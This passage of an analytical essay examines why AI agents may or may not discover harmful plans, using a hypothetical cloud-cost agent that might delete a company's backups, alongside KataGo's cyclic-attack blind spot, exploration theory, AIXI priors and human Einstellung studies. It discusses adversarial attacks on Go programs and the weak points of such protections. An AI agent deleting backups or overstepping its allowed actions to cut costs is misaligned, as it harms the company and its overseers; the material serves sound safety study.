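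Milder forms of the problem occur in real games. In 2010 Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman studied traps in chess, where a plausible move lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. They found that such traps were common even in grandmasters' games, and that UCT could miss ones that an exhaustive search to the same depth would catch. Averaging over many continuations makes a move look good when only one reply refutes it.

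Like the corridor, a fraud that requires months of unpaid favors before it brings in any money offers no early reward, so this kind of search might never find it. Deleting the backups has no such delay before its reward. Even for the fraud, the protection would end if the developers switched to a search that examined every short plan in turn.

### Noise at the root and training on overlooked moves

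According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. With c = 1 and a gap of 0.1, that is enough to try a move only if its prior is at least 0.0035. To stop low priors from perpetuating themselves, the developers added random noise to the priors at the root, the position on the board. They drew the noise from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a total of 1 at random among the legal moves, and set it so that a few moves received most of the total.

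In AlphaGo Zero, whose settings AlphaZero mostly shared, the noise made up a quarter of each root prior. With those settings, it would lift the prior of any given neglected Go move above 0.0035 in roughly one search out of twenty. Over 21 million training games, most moves available in common positions get tried many times. The noise helps less with a move whose value becomes clear only after several further unlikely moves, because positions deeper in the tree get no noise until they arise on the board.

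The network learns to predict the search's visit counts. If a noisy search finds a good move and gives it half the visits, training pushes the move's prior toward 0.5, and later searches examine it immediately. If a move gets no visits, training pushes its prior toward zero. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* argues that this process explores uncertain positions too little and neglects the search's second choices. It proposes starting extra games from those positions and playing out the second choices.

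An experiment with KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, shows how much changing the training positions can do. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes the experiment, which used problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection of Go problems from 1713. Earlier programs, including KataGo, had missed many of the problem's key moves because its shapes rarely occur in ordinary games. Wu trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70% of its games from positions in the problem. Most of those positions came from variations that people had analyzed, but KataGo received no information about which moves people thought best.

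KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest known moves only in the last few days of that week. It also found new moves that appeared to turn a three-point win for Black into a win for White by one or two points. In some lines it still needed tens of thousands of simulations to find what seemed to be the right move. Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that volunteers then continued the training for months and worked out much of the later analysis. The search method had stayed much the same, so the improvement came mainly from practice in the neglected part of the game. Someone who already knew that something was missing had to choose where KataGo practiced.

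Wu later made the method more direct. In KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the training data started from outside positions. Some of these came with a "hint" about an unexpected move that might be good, and the program always added noise to that move and searched it more deeply. The new networks may have been slightly weaker than the old ones in self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom came up there. Judged only by strength in self-play, this repair would not seem worth making, like the zugzwang check in chess.

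KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions continued training, through 2025, against particular blind spots and misjudgments. By April 2026, volunteers had contributed 93 million games to KataGo's public training run. Finding overlooked moves and adding them to the training data can remove many individual blind spots, but deliberate attacks on Go programs have kept turning up new ones.

### How far planning takes an agent from its prior

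The 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, disputes the view that trained AI systems will probably scheme because so many possible goals would lead them to. In the comments, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that planning can take an agent arbitrarily far from what its training first inclined it to do. An opponent disagreed, replying that computing uses resources, so an agent will run only as many simulations as it needs to perform well. Gwern accepted the premise but argued that performing well means achieving as much of the goal as possible, so an agent will keep planning as long as the benefit outweighs the resources used.

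The first-visit formula can express this disagreement in dollars. Suppose deleting the backups would save $3,000 a month, c is 1 and the gap is 0.1. If a simulation costs a thousandth of a cent, overcoming a prior of 1 in 10,000 costs about $10, which the savings would repay within hours. If each simulation requires a language model to work out the consequences and costs a cent, overcoming the same prior costs $10,000, or more than three months' savings. At a cent per simulation, a prior of 1 in 100,000 would cost $1 million to overcome, which the savings would take almost 28 years to repay. Gwern's conclusion holds in the first case and the opponent's in the last.

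The agent also doesn't know about the $3,000 until it has examined the deletion. It has to use its current estimates to decide whether to keep searching, and those estimates make the deletion look unpromising. Gwern replied in effect that even a chance below 1 in 1,000 can justify a closer look if the possible gain is large enough. That is right, but the agent would have to estimate how much it might be missing. The AlphaZero rule only raises a neglected move's bonus on a fixed schedule, without making such an estimate.

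Gwern also pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search with no learned policy at all converges on the best policy, given enough simulations. The corridor problem shows the practical limit of this result, since 10²⁰⁰ simulations will never be available. Gwern's example of AlphaZero is better evidence. Its network began with random moves. No single search went very far from its prior, but each round improved the prior for the next, so the network ended far above human level.

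Training of this kind also spreads the cost of the search across many companies. A million dollars is too much for one company that wants to cut its cloud bill. If a developer spends it training a model that 10,000 companies will use, the cost is $100 per company, and every copy of the model starts with a higher prior on the deletion. Computing costs are therefore a better safeguard for rare decisions that are expensive to simulate than for routine tasks, such as cutting cloud bills, where developers can train a model cheaply and sell it to many companies.

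## Weaknesses that persist in superhuman Go programs

Researchers found a way to beat KataGo almost every time with a program that loses to amateurs. KataGo had by then been public for three years, and many professionals and enthusiasts were using it to analyze their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks of this kind. The second exposes a blind spot that has persisted despite huge increases in search and years of attempts to fix it.

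### Training an opponent for KataGo alone

Self-play teaches a program to beat an opponent that plays as it does. Wang and colleagues instead froze KataGo and trained a new program, the attacker, against it. The attacker began with random moves and learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. In its tree search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. This required the ability to query the network on any position, but no access to its weights. The attacker first faced an early, weak version of KataGo, and the researchers switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

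The first attack took 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in the territory that KataGo had surrounded. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. The Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go score the board as it stands, so KataGo got no points for territory with enemy stones still in it. Human players would have agreed to remove those stones as dead, and KataGo would have won easily.

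Critics called this a scoring technicality. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under those rules and was set to use them. To remove this issue, they barred KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. Another attacker, trained against this version, learned to win by capturing stones, which counts under any rules.

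### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a whole group of the opponent's connected stones by filling the last empty point touching it. The second attacker builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% and does nothing to rescue the ring. The estimate often collapses just one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

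Training this "cyclic" attacker took about 14% of KataGo's own computing. The attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule were as follows.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker wins 97.3% of games against it. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, to 10 million visits, lowers the attacker's win rate to 72%, but KataGo then needs more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

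People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. In more ordinary play, the human needs the head start. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 after starting with two extra stones (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

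Other programs share the weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Those rates are low partly because the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies, and these opponents often replied differently. Human players adapt better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, and others have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

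### Three defenses

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings of stones.

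In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks, which had more than twice as much of this special training, and tried two further defenses. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the second, they trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which mostly combines information from neighboring points.

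They trained new attackers against all of these programs, and every program lost to a cyclic attack. The 27% in the first row comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 56% at 65,536 visits |
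| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth-round attacker | 90%, falling to 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The nine-round defender learned to beat the attackers it had already faced, usually in more than 95% of games, but it did not learn to beat the next one. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to a person and don't make the attacks harder to defend against.

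The two attackers that beat this defender differed greatly in how well they worked when it searched more. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's training compute and almost never won once the defender searched with 4,096 visits. A developer who had tested only that attacker might have thought the problem nearly solved. The ninth-round attacker used 26% of the defender's training compute and still won 42% of games when the defender searched with 16 times as many visits.

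The "gift" attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back. Finding this attack took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. The mistake plays out within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgment of rings.

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. The bottleneck is finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much computing as the defense in the nine-round experiment.

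### Attempts since 2025

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 openings that already contained a ring and let the original attacker play on. The attacker succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 24% against the mixed one. That is a large improvement, but they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and newly trained attackers broke the earlier defenses.

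David Wu, KataGo's creator, told Go Magic in an interview published in March 2026 that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because people have added so many examples. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved. Even ordinary races to capture involve groups with different numbers of empty points and different eye sizes, and sometimes three or four groups at once. Adding a ring multiplies the combinations, and some will always be missing from the examples.

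KataGo's first official release with support for transformer networks, which are stronger than its earlier ones, came out in July 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream a month later that people could beat the best Go programs, even after giving them nine stones, by pretending to be hopeless at the game and playing messy moves. His remark fits the cyclic attack but is too general to show whether the newest networks are vulnerable.

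### Why practice didn't correct the mistake

Large rings seldom occur in normal games, so a network evaluates them using patterns it has learned from other groups. Wu gives an example of a pattern that fails for these rings. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye is usually false, rather than real, if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. In a group that loops back on itself, however, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. People also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand it once someone explains it.

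Self-play provides no such explanation, and it corrects a misjudgment only if the games expose it. Both players use the same network, so if it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the ring's owner doesn't defend it and the other player doesn't try to capture it. The game can then end without exposing the error. Training with a different opponent exposed it because that opponent was rewarded for whatever beat KataGo, however foolish the moves looked.

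Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, since the transformer program had the same weakness as the convolutional ones. The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests a broader explanation. They trained their two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from the ring positions. In both cases the training data contained very few rings.

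This also explains why more search helps only gradually. Until the search reaches the capture, it scores positions with the same network, which evaluates them as wins. Stockfish had the same problem with fortresses. If the network also gives low priors to the moves that would save the ring, the search will take longer to try them.

### From rings to backups

KataGo shows that a large blind spot can persist in a system that is far better than any person at its task. The blind spot remained when the search grew 2,400-fold, and variants remained after training aimed directly at removing it. So the cloud agent could, in principle, become excellent at cutting bills and still consistently underrate the savings from deleting the backups.

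The resemblance is only partial, though. KataGo evaluates the position turn after turn and wrongly rates it as winning, rather than overlooking the ring. This is evidence that misjudgments can last, but it has less bearing on plans that an agent never generates. KataGo's error is also a failure to detect a danger, like the errors of the coding agents that destroyed data by accident.

KataGo's blind spot formed by accident around shapes that were rare in training. Harmful strategies may be more familiar to an agent, since a model trained on engineers' writing will have read a great deal about deleting files. Developers could deliberately try to create a blind spot around the backups, but the Go defenses suggest that it might be narrow. Researchers knew exactly which kind of position they wanted KataGo to handle, yet training still carried over poorly from one ring of stones to another. Training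 an agent to ignore the delete command might likewise leave it free to erase the backups by setting their retention period to zero days.

The history of the attack also suggests how such a gap would be discovered. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through three years of heavy use because hardly anyone played in the way that exposes it. Then a program that started from random moves found it, using a fraction of the compute that went into training KataGo. A company could similarly train a second agent and reward it for every saving the cloud agent missed, and the second agent wouldn't need to understand why the first had left the backups alone.

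KataGo takes no part in such a search. Its network doesn't change during or after a game, so it can lose to the same trick a hundred times in a row. It also can't read Wu's explanation of false eyes, which a human player needs to hear only once or twice. A language-model agent can read a description of its own mistake, so its blind spots may be much easier to correct than KataGo's.

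## Learners that stop exploring for good

KataGo's network stops changing when its training ends, but an agent that goes on learning from its own results can also keep a blind spot. Most of its new evidence concerns the actions it takes. If it stops trying an option, which is sometimes the rational choice, it may never find out that it misjudged that option.

### What Q-learning needs to find the best policy

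In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, observes the new state and receives a numerical reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and one two steps away counts for 81%.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest methods. The agent keeps a table with a number for every action in every state. The number is its estimate of the total discounted reward if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the agent moves the estimate part of the way toward

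reward received + discount × highest estimate in the new state

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the true values, which determine the best policy. Their proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and adjustments that shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that the agent never stops trying every action in every state. If the cloud agent's table gives "delete the backups" a value of zero and the agent never tries it, the value stays at zero however much the agent learns about idle machines.

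A common way to meet the last condition is to usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that such simple methods are enough in the standard setting, where the agent can return to the same states. They aren't enough for an agent that keeps entering new states. A chatbot, for example, never returns to the same point in a conversation, so it can't try every reply there repeatedly.

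### A lock with 20 choices

Even where the condition can hold, trying everything may take far too long. Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. Any mistake sends the agent back to the start, and it gets no reward until the lock opens. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10¹² attempts. That many attempts would take roughly 13 days in a simulator that runs a million a second, and two million years at one a minute.

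Until the first success, every estimate in the agent's table stays at zero, so the table gives it no guidance. If each correct choice also carries a small penalty, the agent learns to avoid those choices. An agent that acts randomly 10% of the time then makes each correct choice with probability 2.5% and opens the lock about once in 10³² attempts.

The lock is easy to open for an agent that can see how far it has got and records what it has tried at each step. It makes at most three mistakes at each of the 20 steps, so it opens the lock by its 61st attempt.

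The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* showed this difference in practice. The player has to climb ladders and get past a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen. It explored by occasionally taking random actions, and it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A few years later Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber built Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Without any knowledge specific to the game, it averaged more than 43,000 points.

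Go-Explore could return to a situation by loading a saved copy of the game. Nobody can reload a real company this way, but a developer can train the cloud agent on a simulated one. A long series of unrewarded steps therefore protects much better against random exploration than against an agent that can save its progress.

### Training that makes the best action rarer

Other methods adjust the policy directly. In softmax policy gradient, each action has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Each training step changes the score by an amount proportional to

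frequency of the state × probability of the action × advantage of the action

The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average. If an action has a probability of one in a million, its score barely moves, even when its advantage is large. An action may look bad early in training but turn out to be the best once the agent has learned how to follow it up. By then its probability may be so low that it takes a very long time to recover.

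In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem where such delays compound. Each state has at most three actions, all equally likely at the start. The problem contains a chain of states, and the time needed to learn each one is at least roughly the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes about 30,000, and continuing in steps of two, the next take 6 million, 13 billion and 10¹⁵. The total grows faster than exponentially with the agent's planning horizon.

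The update rule causes this result, not a shortage of data, because Li and colleagues assumed that the learner computes every update exactly. With natural policy gradient, a variant that compensates for low probabilities, the number of updates needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues point out that this variant underlies PPO, a widely used training method. In practice, though, a learner estimates its updates from actions it has sampled, so under any update rule it can't learn from the reward of an action it never samples. The same difficulty arises when developers train language models this way.

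### When stopping is the best decision

Economists study exploration through bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. As Bergemann and Välimäki explain in *Bandit Problems*, the agent has to balance trying each option to find the best one against using the one it believes is best.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices. He showed that even if the shop makes the best possible use of the evidence, it has a nonzero chance of settling on the worse price and charging it forever.

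For example, suppose an agent can choose between an option that always pays 0.55 and an untried option that pays either 1 or 0. The untried option pays 1 in 80% of cases, so it is much better on average. The agent doesn't know this and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its discount factor is 0.9.

John Gittins found the optimal rule for such problems in the 1970s. The agent calculates an index for each option and picks the one with the highest index. An uncertain option's index is the sure payoff per turn that would be as attractive as trying the option with the freedom to switch later. The index is higher than the expected payoff because a trial may reveal that the option is good. The values below, for a discount of 0.75, come from Gittins's 1979 table, as *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces it.

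| Results of the untried option | Expected payoff | Index at discount 0.75 | Index at discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| One success, one failure | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| One success, two failures | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

At first the untried option's index of 0.70 beats the sure option's 0.55, so the agent tries it. In one case out of five the trial fails and the index drops to 0.50. The agent then switches to the sure option, which gives it no information about the other one, so the index stays at 0.50 and the agent never goes back.

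Other learners give up later. For roughly the first dozen trials, the optimal rule amounts to leaving as soon as failures outnumber successes. With a true success rate of 80%, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is 0.2 / 0.8, so about one learner in four permanently abandons the better option. None of them has reasoned incorrectly. After a single failure, the agent still assigns a 20% chance to the abandoned option being better than the sure one, but the expected loss from testing it further exceeds the expected gain.

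More patient agents explore more. At a discount factor of 0.99, the index after one failure is still about 0.70, so the agent tries again. According to *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019), the index for very patient agents behaves like the highest average payoff that is still plausible. Patience makes permanent mistakes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a much broader class of bandit problems.

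Safety also depends on how many copies of an agent are learning. If ten copies learn separately, the chance that all ten abandon the better option is about one in a million, and a developer who compares their results will notice the ones that kept trying it. If the copies share one record from the start, they behave like a single learner, and one early failure can lead them all to abandon the better option.

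### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but it won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this cat in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. People and organizations often seem to dislike risk and change. Denrell and March argued that learning alone can produce this apparent dislike, because learners repeat what has worked and avoid what has failed.

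Learners can stop exploring an option for good because they underrate it, avoid it, and so get no data that could correct the estimate. If they overrate an option, they keep choosing it and discover the mistake.

Suppose an option gains or loses a dollar with equal probability, so its true average is zero. Each learner tries it once. Those who lose a dollar stop, with an estimate of −1. Those who gain a dollar try once more and end up with an estimate of 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. The average estimate across all learners is −0.25, below the true average of zero.

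Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that this bias remains even when learners only sample an option less after a bad result, rather than avoid it completely. If the losers in the example try one more time and the winners three more times, the average estimate is still −0.125. A trained agent that rarely tries an unpromising action will therefore also tend to underrate it.

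The cloud agent could acquire a blind spot this way. Suppose it deletes one set of backups, and the storage provider charges a fee because the files are less than 90 days old. The bill doesn't fall, so the agent concludes that deleting backups saves nothing. It never learns that it could delete older backups without a fee.

The company would be safer after that, but only because the agent had already deleted some backups. The protection also depends on the agent being penalized quickly. If the first deletion had lowered the bill, the agent would have been rewarded months before a disk failed and anyone needed the files. The hot stove effect steers agents away from actions that soon lower their own reward, so it doesn't prevent the many harmful actions that lower it later or not at all.

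### An ideal agent that never leaves its policy

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a prior probability, typically higher for shorter programs. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what perfect reasoning from a prior can achieve.

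*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the wrong prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. If the policy is "never touch the backups", the paper's "dogmatic prior" gives a high probability to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but that the first departure from it brings zero reward forever.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a small number ε sets the strength of the prior. The threatening hypothesis gets a weight of 1/2, and all the ordinary hypotheses together get ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure of the threat. Departing from the policy yields nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so the expected value of departing is at most

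ε / (1 + ε) ≈ 0.0099

The agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience doesn't weaken the threat, because both kinds of hypothesis predict the same observations until the agent departs from the policy. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn to predict the results of other actions.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep following a very poor policy. In a bandit problem, it can keep AIXI choosing any option whose expected reward is above zero. When the task is to predict a sequence of bits, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

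Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, and a designer is unlikely to choose one by accident. But researchers have no agreed test for which priors are natural, and the distortion needn't be extreme. With ε = 0.01, each ordinary hypothesis keeps 1/200 of its original weight.

The block may fail if the policy's expected reward falls below ε, because the agent then has little to lose by departing from the policy. For the cloud agent, this could happen once the harmless savings run out.

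Adding exploration can end the block sooner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary hypotheses. If the agent then departed from the policy and received any reward, it would know the threat was false.

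### Agents that never stop exploring

The opposite approach is to design an agent that is sure to recover from any bad start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of this goal in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible shrinks to zero over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

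They proved that no agent with a deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, for any computable discounting rule. Suppose pressing "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives none. To do well, the agent must eventually stop pressing "down" many times in a row. But in another environment that looks the same up to that time, a long enough run of "down" presses would unlock a reward of 1 on every later press, and the agent never discovers this.

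Lattimore and Hutter's agent meets the weak standard with ordinary discounting, but it isn't computable. It never stops exploring completely, but it explores in random bursts that become rarer and longer. On their schedule, it spends roughly a hundred of its first million steps exploring.

Cohen and colleagues (2019) later showed that an agent that acts partly at random can meet even the strong standard. Such an agent can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring falls toward zero. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

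Both standards compare the agent with the best that anyone could do from its present position. An agent that has walked into a trap with no exit therefore counts as optimal, since nobody could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They treat the second outcome as incapacity, because an agent able to act freely in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself.

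The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. In such an environment, an agent that has tried something a thousand times still can't rule out that the next attempt will unlock maximal reward for good. To be sure of doing well in every computable environment, it has to keep trying everything. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 20,000.

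The theorem covers any event, including "the agent deletes the company's backups". A strongly asymptotically optimal cloud agent would eventually delete them unless the opportunity disappeared, so it can't have a permanent blind spot around the backups. But an agent that cares about its future rewards has good reason not to be strongly asymptotically optimal.

In an example from the same paper, AIXI stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt would be worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying, possibly one step before the rewards would have begun. Cohen and colleagues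 consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

They propose another agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They note that a mentor may be unable to recognize some sequences of actions as dangerous but still avoid them because they are complicated and unfamiliar. In that case, the mentor's blind spots make exploration safer. However, when Mentee isn't deferring, it acts on its own predictions, so it can still carry out a plan the mentor never tried if it expects a high reward.

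### Learning about an option without trying it

Whether an agent escapes a blind spot depends on its prior, its patience and how much it explores, as well as its intelligence. AIXI reasons perfectly from its prior, but the wrong prior can keep it on a poor policy forever. The optimal bandit learner abandons the better option in about a quarter of cases.

Most of these results, though, concern agents that can learn an option's reward only by trying it. In the bandit example, the untried option's index stays at 0.50 because the agent learns nothing about that option from its other choices. An agent with a good model of the world can often work out the result in advance. Without deleting anything, the cloud agent can see on the bill that backup storage costs $3,000 a month and read in the provider's terms when the fee for early deletion applies.

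Such information can also undermine a false belief about a threat. If other companies' agents have deleted backups without being shut down, an ordinary agent will probably conclude that it could do the same. AIXI would keep its dogmatic belief despite this evidence, because the belief is only about what happens when AIXI itself departs from the policy.

A good model therefore removes much of the protection that comes from never having tried something. It helps an agent less with options the agent never considers. The cloud agent can quickly calculate from the bill how much deleting the backups would save, but only if it thinks of deleting them. People often fail to think of options that they could evaluate just as easily.

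## Options that people do not think of

People run airlines and win chess tournaments while considering only a tiny share of what they could do. Psychologists have identified some of the options that people leave out, and measured how far skill, rewards and time to think lead people to consider them.

### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a planning game with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move gained or lost a fixed number of points. Players started from a random box and had two to eight moves to collect as many points as they could. Half the time, they had to commit to the whole sequence before making the first move.

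Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the player's group. The largest gain was 140 in every group. In the 140 group, players could always do equally well without taking a large loss, so ignoring any route that included one saved effort without lowering their score. In the 70 group, ignoring those routes lowered players' scores. From one box, for example, the best three-move route loses 70, loses 20 and then gains 140, for a total gain of 50, while the best route that avoids the large loss ends 20 points down.

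Players usually took the 50-point route when those three moves were the whole problem. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, players tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain that followed it.

Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the players' choices. A model in which players examined every route to its end predicted 77% of the choices. In the best model, which predicted 91%, players could stop examining a route at any point, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss, and could be drawn to boxes that had paid well before. By this model's estimates, 40 of the 46 players were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. Players also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but that didn't explain the stopping.

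Players in the 70 group lost the most income by not looking further, yet they stopped about as readily as the others. Their pay depended partly on their results, so they had an incentive to keep looking, but it had no visible effect. The stakes were small and the session lasted only an hour and a half, so larger rewards or longer practice might change the habit.

Like the corridor problem in tree search, this habit hides plans that get worse before they get better.

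### A familiar checkmate

People who know a good solution can also miss a better one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins had people solve five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method. Over 80% of them then missed a shorter method on the next puzzles. When only the shorter method would work, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the first five puzzles. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect.

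Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested chess players for the effect in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008). They showed 34 strong players a position with two forced wins and asked for the shortest win. One was a smothered mate, a well-known five-move checkmate that uses a queen sacrifice. The other was a less familiar checkmate in three. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

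| Players | Found the three-move mate with the familiar mate available | With the familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (strong club players) | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | Not tested | 0% |

All the experts could find the shorter mate once the familiar one was gone. With the familiar mate available, they did about as well as players rated roughly 600 points lower did without it. A player rated that much lower would have practically no chance against them in an ordinary game.

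None of the six grandmasters showed the effect, but six is a small sample. The curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the players' ratings gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate and an average Candidate Master a 1% chance. In a second experiment with four other positions, grandmasters and International Masters together found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%.

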